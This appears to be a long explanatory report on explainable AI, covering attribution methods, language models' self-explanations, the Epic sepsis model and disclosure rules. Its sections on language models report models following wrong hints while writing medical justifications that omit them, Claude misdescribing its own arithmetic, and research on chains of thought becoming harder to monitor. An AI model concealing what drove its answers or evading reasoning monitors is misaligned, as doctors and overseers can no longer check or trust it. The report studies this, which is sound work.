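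The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about COMPAS defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when ranking individual pixels. In a separate survey, participants saw conflicting explanations and said how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

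Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the loan example, LIME gives the effect of a small change, while SHAP divides up the difference from a stand-in. An applicant told "the main reason" wouldn't know which of these it refers to.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be useless for predicting how a model's output would respond to a change in an input, which is what people usually want to know. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the inputs' contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output for the stand-in inputs used for comparison. If a model has only one input, that input's contribution must equal the whole difference. A positive contribution then means only that the output is above average, and raising the input slightly could still lower the output.

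The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user wants to tell from a contribution whether the score is rising or falling near the applicant. For any rule the user adopts,

worst-case specificity ≤ 1 − worst-case sensitivity

and a coin toss does as well as that. The proof takes one model that rises near the applicant and another that falls, then adjusts both far from the applicant until they have the same contribution. The theorem needs a class of models flexible enough for this adjustment, which ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models.

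A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could predict if raising or lowering an input by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. They recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary, which takes more work but measures the effect directly.

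Retraining can change an explanation too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider inputs that carry much the same information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the ratio. No ranking of the inputs by importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same across both, and always put one input above the other. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but the average may not describe the single model that refused an applicant.

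### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

A refused applicant may want to challenge the decision instead of learning how to qualify next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods give little help with this. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval, and suppose this pattern really is an error. The researchers prove that such an error shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases like the applicant's, so its decision about this applicant could still be right. They prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that finds simple rules under which a decision rarely changes. Most models are wrong somewhere, so a lender has little reason to reverse a decision on this evidence.

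They identify three better grounds for a challenge:

- The lender used incorrect information, and the correct information would change the decision.
- The lender ignored relevant evidence. A student accused of cheating, for example, might have dated drafts of the essay.
- Other models, built in the same way and equally accurate, disagree about the applicant.

The last of these gives a minimum chance of error. If 30 of 100 such models would approve the loan and 70 would refuse it, either the 30 or the 70 are wrong given the applicant's information, so a model picked at random from the 100 had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Nobody has to understand the model to use these grounds, but the applicant needs to know what information the lender used and be able to try corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose letting applicants choose a limited set of inputs and run the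 model on them.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, explain more generally why one explanation reveals so little. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the prediction alone does. Gradients, counterfactuals, SHAP and Anchors are all uninformative when the model could be arbitrarily complex, but informative when it is suitably simple. For instance, the slope of a score at one point is a guide to nearby scores only if the slope can't change abruptly.

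This partly supports Rudin, since the explanations work best for models that are already fairly simple. It also suggests that the lender could address the problem by guaranteeing a limit on how sharply the score can change. But even an informative explanation only describes the model. An applicant who wants to show that a refusal was wrong also needs evidence that they would repay.

### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

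Explanations would be most valuable if they helped people notice bad advice. In a randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases and predictions from a deliberately biased AI. *An Exploratory Study*, a later paper on language models and urological images, reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. A useful explanation would have to prevent some of that loss.

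A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found no sign that explanations help people resist wrong AI advice. Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved decisions overall, but apparently by making people more willing to agree with an AI that was often right. That willingness could do harm if the AI is biased against a group of patients.

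*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them. But their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which explanations based on features or rules often had no benefit over showing the prediction alone.

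In medicine, most of the benefit of AI assistance seems to come from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review also includes a trial that randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three kinds of explanation. Those who received counterfactual images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than the other two groups, though greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

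Some trials have been more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one, but its researchers acknowledge that they tested only cases in which the AI was right. In such a trial, anything that makes people agree with the AI will improve their accuracy, including a persuasive but unfaithful explanation.

An explanation can also distract people from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. Several participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but acceptance rates didn't change significantly. Participants looked at the explanation more and at the plan less. A doctor who reads an explanation instead of checking the scan could miss an error that the scan would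 reveal.

### Explanations as clues for developers

Developers have more use for these methods because they can test the explanations. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that heatmaps of chest X-rays highlighted the left/right markers, then swapped the markers between patients and found that the network used them. If the heatmaps had been misleading, the swap would have made little difference and the researchers would have lost some time. A patient or applicant who receives a false explanation usually can't run such an experiment.

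Günther and colleagues accept that their negative results may not matter much for debugging. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) likewise treats explanations as one signal alongside other tests. It also proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would spare developers some confusion, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

Developers still need to choose their methods carefully, because a saliency map that stays the same when the weights are random can't help them find a fault in the trained weights. Treating a low score as proof that an input doesn't matter is also risky. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which concluded that entry requirements with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Their theorem shows that this doesn't follow, because an input can have a Shapley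 value of zero even when the output depends heavily on it.

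## Can a language model explain its own decision?

LIME and SHAP are separate programs that explain a model from outside, whereas a language model can write an explanation of its own decision. A doctor can ask why it flagged a possible blood clot and get a clear answer in ordinary English, but the model generates that answer the same way it generates all its other text.

Training pushes a language model towards text that resembles what people write and that readers find correct or useful. It doesn't normally check whether an explanation matches the computation that produced the answer, so it doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. Suppose a model refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's postcode. If the loan officer asks why, the model might cite the applicant's short credit history, because lenders often give that reason. The explanation would be fluent, relevant and factually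 correct, but it would leave out the postcode.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or with its answer, can therefore affect the answer if it comes first. With x for the question, r for the reasoning, a for the answer and e for a later explanation, there are two orders:

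- **Reasoning first:** the model draws r from Pr(r | x), then a from Pr(a | x, r).
- **Answer first:** the model draws a from Pr(a | x), then e from Pr(e | x, a).

If a language model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation can't have caused the answer, although it may still describe the cause correctly. Reasoning written before the answer can cause it but doesn't have to. If Pr(a | x, r), the probability of answer a given input x and reasoning r, is the same for every r the model might write, the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

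Many current models write a long chain of thought that the user never sees, then an answer with a short explanation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and some of Anthropic's models showed no reasoning by default. The reasons a doctor reads may therefore have been written after the model reached its answer.

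### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

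Claude's written reasoning was more faithful when it found the square root of 0.64. One of the steps it wrote out was the square root of 64, and the researchers found internal activity representing that step. For the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no sign of it. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead to that answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so it could have missed a calculation. The arithmetic case is stronger evidence because the researchers found Claude using a different method from the one it described.

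### Removing a stated reason

Outsiders can't trace the computation inside a commercial model, but they can change its input. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice medical questions. Each model had to give an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and quote the phrase in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again.

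| Model | Correct on original questions | Correct after a removal | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons often didn't drive the answers. But a reason can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy and describes a severe reaction to penicillin, and a model cites both entries when it advises against amoxicillin. Removing either entry alone leaves the advice unchanged because the other is enough, so this test would count both reasons as having no effect. Removing both would show that they mattered.

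Exam questions often contain this kind of redundancy. In the paper's example, a baby has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease. Blanking out "recurrent bacterial infections" removes very little, because the next sentence also mentions his bacterial infections, and a good doctor would give the same diagnosis without the phrase. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can't capture how steps work together, so it gives only a lower limit on their influence.

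Their figures also show that removals spoiled more answers than they corrected. They write that the reverse is true, and take this as a further sign of unfaithful reasoning. For GPT-5, removals corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, but there were 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so about 2.5 answers were corrected and 4.6 spoiled. This fits the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same calculation gives a net loss for the other two models.

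The experiment also changed the question but left the written reasoning unchanged, so it can't show whether that reasoning affected the answer. It tested whether each quoted fact was necessary for the answer, and most weren't.

### Wrong hints

The second main experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is better evidence of unfaithfulness. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning followed by an answer. They then used a keyword search to count how many explanations mentioned relying on the hint.

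| Model | Correct with no hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong answer hinted at | Acknowledged the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The wrong hints clearly changed most of the answers, but GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints. Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them, so mentioning a hint didn't make it more accurate. None of the three models mentioned the hint when it was right.

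With only 100 questions, the percentages are uncertain by several points, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance. The keyword search could have missed subtle acknowledgements, and the prompt, which asked for a few sentences of medical reasoning, may not have made clear that the explanation should mention the hint. Following a hint can also be reasonable, since a user who supplies the answer may well know it. But a doctor reading the explanation would still need to know that the answer came from the hint.

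A hospital record can contain the same kind of hint. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. They tested three models on 8,627 questions, adding either an invented medical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the models' responses mentioned the addition.

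| Model | Followed invented claim | Followed bare assertion | Response mentioned claim | Response mentioned assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion had more influence than the invented evidence, but the responses mentioned it less. When the assertion seemed to come from an authority, it raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 points when it came from the patient. A mistaken diagnosis in a consultant's note may therefore be more dangerous than one suggested by a patient.

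The misleading addition came up much more often in the full chain of thought than in the response. For the first two models, whose chains of thought are public, it appeared in 81% to 98% of them. However, Linzmayer and Elhadad cite Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* for the finding that reasoning models often disclosed an influential hint less than 20% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and questions differed and Linzmayer and Elhadad counted any mention of the addition, even if the model didn't acknowledge relying on it.

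A chain of thought can also affect an answer while leaving out what shaped the reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which the DeepSeek model had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading addition to the question. They cut each one off at various points, attached the first part to a clean copy of the question, and had the model finish it 30 times. The clean question contained nothing misleading, so any increase in the chance of the wrong answer had to come from the partial reasoning. When the misleading addition was an invented claim, about a third of the reasoning was typically enough to make the model give the wrong answer half the time. When it was a bare assertion, this took almost three-quarters. The sample came from one small model.

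### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make a chain of thought less useful to someone checking it: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Later training by trial and error, or on text generated by other models, could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers call both abilities imperfect measures, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

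The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If medical questions are similar, a model could reach many routine diagnoses without needing any of the reasoning it writes.

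Extra training may partly reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. The method helped with three models whose reasoning had become less revealing after other training, and with models that didn't have this problem. But a chain of thought that predicts the output well could still omit a hint, so developers would need to test for omissions separately.

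### What written reasoning is good for

Written reasoning is most informative when a problem is too hard to solve without it. A model that must track twenty intermediate results has to write at least some of them in the text, where a reader can find a mistake. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs. Linzmayer and Elhadad found a similar advantage in medicine. A second language model, told what to look for, caught 78% of the misled decisions when it read an open model's chain of thought, and raised false alarms on 5% of the others. It never caught more than 32% when it read only the visible responses.

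An unfaithful explanation can also contain a good argument. If a model suggests a scan for a blood clot and cites the patient's swollen leg and surgery last week, the doctor can check both facts and decide whether they justify the scan. The argument is equally strong whatever led the model to suggest the scan. But the explanation could still mislead the doctor by leaving out a relevant fact.

People misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They gave plausible reasons for their choice, as Claude did when explaining its arithmetic, but none of them mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that position could have affected them.

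Medicine already relies on doctors' accounts of their own reasoning. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that tools for assessing doctors' reasoning generally depend on the assumption that what doctors write or say meaningfully reflects how they think. It would be unfair to reject a model's explanations because they fail a test that doctors' explanations might also fail. Still, one model may advise thousands of doctors, so a hidden influence on its advice could affect many more patients than one doctor's habit would.

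A model is also easier to test than a person. A doctor who has diagnosed a patient can't forget the case and diagnose it again with one fact removed, but a hospital can run a model with and without that fact as often as it likes. Few researchers have tested medical explanations this way. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that removed stated reasons to see whether they caused the answers, and it used multiple-choice questions. Researchers know little about how faithful models' explanations are when they write about long, real patient records.

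### What a doctor or loan officer can conclude

A doctor can treat a model's stated reasons as an argument and check it against the patient's record and medical knowledge, but this takes expertise. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated GPT-5's answers as clearly more accurate and complete than those of the other two models, while the laypeople found all three about equally trustworthy.

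The doctor can't conclude that the stated reasons produced the answer, or that nothing else influenced it. Of the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention the bare assertion, 61% adopted the assertion's wrong answer. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the model a copy of the record that includes the symptoms and test results but leaves out earlier diagnoses.

A loan officer can test a model's stated reason for a decision by changing the fact it refers to. If the model refuses an applicant and cites high debts, the officer can lower the debts in a copy of the application and run it several times, since a model's answers can vary. If the model consistently approves the loan, the debts mattered in this case. If it still refuses, the debts may have been irrelevant, or another problem may have been enough for a refusal, so the officer would need to change both.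 The officer would also have to change the applicant's postcode to find out whether it mattered, even if the explanation never mentioned it.

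## What happened when hospitals relied on a sepsis model they could not inspect?

In 2018, the electronic health record company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care.

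Neither version of the model is a neural network. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression (one fitted with a penalty for large weights), so its opacity came from secrecy. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the researchers who tested it raised concerns about that secrecy.

Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates. The model would be hard to follow even if Epic published every tree. But Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed version 2, so hospital analysts can learn more about it than outside researchers can.

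### From the patient's record to the bedside

Suppose a patient arrives in the emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse. Nurses enter her vital signs and their assessments in her record, and the laboratory adds her blood results. Version 2 of the model combines these with her age, diagnoses, medications, procedures and earlier use of the hospital. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a new score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

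*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how version 1 of the model alerted staff in two Houston emergency departments. Once a patient's score reached 6, the threshold Epic recommended, a pop-up message interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart. The doctor then had to decide whether to act on it.

These alerts gave little useful warning. Of the 5,433 visits in 2023 that involved sepsis, 3,180 had no alert, and only 550 had an alert in the six hours before sepsis began. In half of the cases where a patient had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

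### The 2021 test of version 1

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, it would therefore catch about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and raise false alarms for about 170 other patients.

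Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was about method. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that the model produced after clinicians had already intervened, and they defined sepsis differently from Epic. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone.

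The model's measured performance can depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the model on 198,494 hospital visits, and its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

### How the model could follow doctors instead of warning them

Version 1 of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected a serious infection and ordered antibiotics, the score rose, so the alert may have appeared only after the doctor had acted.

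This problem is easy to miss when testing a model. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 80 of these 100 before the patients meet the formal definition of sepsis, and for 90 of the other 900. A model that used only antibiotic orders would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85, yet it would never identify a patient whom the doctors had missed. If the test counted only scores from before the orders, every patient would have the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.

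Version 1 seems to have had this problem. Kamran and colleagues (2024), cited by Dutta and colleagues, found that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment. But antibiotic orders may not explain the whole drop, since Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list them as one of several possible reasons for version 1's poor results.

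Version 2 depends less on what doctors have already done. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong, Currey and colleagues measured it before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture (a test for microbes). Under the same definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they counted only scores from before antibiotic or culture orders, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The scores may partly reflect doctors' suspicions, or the patients left after this restriction may have had more similar risks, making them harder to rank.

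Whether a patient counts as having sepsis also depends on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, the definition Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. If the model correctly identified a patient whose sepsis nobody treated, the study would count the alert as a false alarm. A warning would be most valuable for these patients, and neither the model's weights nor its AUROC would show how many there are.

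### Alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found the problem was widespread. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases to 21% three weeks after.

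Part of the rise came from a 35% fall in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, the fall in patients would have raised the share to 14%. But alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the model had become worse at detecting sepsis. Many Covid-19 patients were dangerously ill, and an alert may have correctly flagged that. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have led to unsuitable treatment.

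### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. For comparison, they set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
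| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

(The last row is calculated from the published figures.)

Version 2 of the sepsis model did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%.

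One hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay tends to be more complicated and harder to predict.

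The excluded patients met the definition of sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if the blood count is missing, because those scores vary too much. This is sensible, but it means that the 60% sensitivity doesn't cover every patient with sepsis. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9% of cases, or about 42% of the total. No model could have given much warning in the excluded cases, but hospitals still need another way to find them.

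### Why most alarms are false

Michigan's positive predictive value follows from three figures: the share of encounters that involved sepsis (4.1% after the exclusions), the model's sensitivity (60%) and its specificity (83%). At that rate of sepsis, 10,000 encounters would include 410 with sepsis and 9,590 without.

- Correct alarms: 60% of 410 = 246
- False alarms: 17% of 9,590 = 1,630
- Positive predictive value: 246 / (246 + 1,630) = 13%

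The general formula, where p is the share of patients with sepsis, is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If sepsis were twice as common at Michigan, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 24%. Specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97.4% for half the alarms to be correct at the actual rate of sepsis.

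The calculation also shows that Michigan may have gained more from version 2 than the small rise in positive predictive value, from 12% in the 2021 study to 13% in the newer one, suggests. Version 1 caught only a third of cases in a group where 7% had sepsis, while version 2 caught 60% in a group where sepsis was much rarer. However, the two studies also defined sepsis differently.

### How many alerts staff would see

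These figures count each hospital stay once, but the model scores each patient repeatedly, and the median Michigan patient received 93 scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues also counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By this measure, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested version 2, without local adjustment, at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score but 0.62 when they assessed predictions throughout the stay. At a threshold of 25, the model produced about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Using only the highest score hides many of these false alerts, because ten for the same patient count as one.

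A hospital can mute further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

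None of these studies measured whether version 2 saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's original model. But the study compared patients before and after the alerts were introduced, and it used billing codes to identify those with sepsis. Staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts helped nobody.

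### What inspection could have revealed

Anyone able to inspect version 1 could have seen some of its weaknesses. They would have found antibiotics in the list of inputs and seen from the weights how much antibiotics raised the score. A description of how Epic built the model would have shown that it relied on billing codes.

Someone has to measure a sepsis model's performance in each hospital, because it depends on the patients and on how staff work. Inspecting the model couldn't have shown that it would miss two-thirds of Michigan's sepsis cases, how many alerts nurses would receive during a pandemic, or which threshold was right for each hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which researchers could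 discover only by comparing hospitals.

Neural networks need local testing just as much, because they can also learn to predict sepsis from doctors' orders and raise mostly false alarms about a rare condition. But disclosure would help less with a network, because a list of inputs would reveal that it used antibiotic orders, but its weights wouldn't show how much those orders mattered.

The Epic model's failures are not evidence that neural networks perform worse than simpler models. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that studies of several other sepsis models have reported better results than those for version 2. One of these models, COMPOSER, is a neural network. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different patients.

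### What US rules require vendors to disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some clinical software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must make recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgement. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

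FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on January 29, explains that software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review. At FDA's public meeting in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Disclosing more to doctors therefore wouldn't by itself exempt a sepsis alarm from device rules. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce those rules for software that gives a single risk score if one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, including that clinicians have enough time for review.

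The guidance recommends that vendors seeking the exemption for their software disclose the required inputs, the data behind the model and the results of validation studies, and explain in plain language how the model works. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected values for the particular patient. These recommendations cover proprietary and complex models too, but they are not binding and do not include publishing a model's weights.

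A separate federal rule covers vendors of certified health record software, which more than 96% of hospitals use, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The rule, issued by the federal health-IT office (ONC, 2024), requires these vendors to provide a "model card" for any predictive tool they supply with the software. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* explains that the card should let health care organisations see how the vendor developed, trained and validated the tool.

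The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed abolishing the model card requirement in December 2025. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still listed the change as a proposal in August 2026. The requirement still stands, but Holland & Knight (2026) note that under the proposal it would end on the day the office publishes a final rule. After that, hospitals that wanted the same information would have to negotiate with the vendor for it.

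## What must a lender be able to tell a refused applicant?

Lenders in the United States and the European Union must by law be able to give refused applicants reasons. A lender that uses a black-box model must therefore be able to get a few understandable reasons out of it for any refusal. Disclosure rules for clinical software do not go as far, since they mostly concern what a vendor tells a hospital.

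### From credit file to refusal

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender obtains her credit file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, list five parts of the file that matter most for a score: the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, how much of the available credit is in use, and the mix of loan types. A model uses these to estimate the probability p that she will default. Lenders usually convert that probability into a score:

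score = a₁ + a₂ ln(p / (1 − p))

The constants a₁ and a₂ set the scale, and a₂ is negative so that safer applicants score higher. In this invented example, a score of 600 means a 5% risk of default, and every 40 points below that doubles the odds of default, so a score of 560 means a risk of about 9.5%.

The lender also needs a cut-off. If it earns $300 on a loan the borrower repays and loses $5,700 on one she doesn't, it breaks even at a 5% risk of default. That risk corresponds to a score of 600, so the lender refuses anyone who scores lower, including the applicant, who scores 560.

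### How a lender finds the "principal reasons"

US lenders have to state the principal reasons for a refusal. This is fairly easy with logistic regression, because the score is a sum and the lender can see how many points each input contributed. But the lender still has to decide whose points to compare the applicant's with. The official commentary on Regulation B, the main US rule on refusal notices, has long allowed lenders to use either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the cut-off.

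| Input | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, just above the cut-off | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 190 | 250 | 200 | **60** | 10 |
| Card balances | 170 | 205 | 198 | 35 | **28** |
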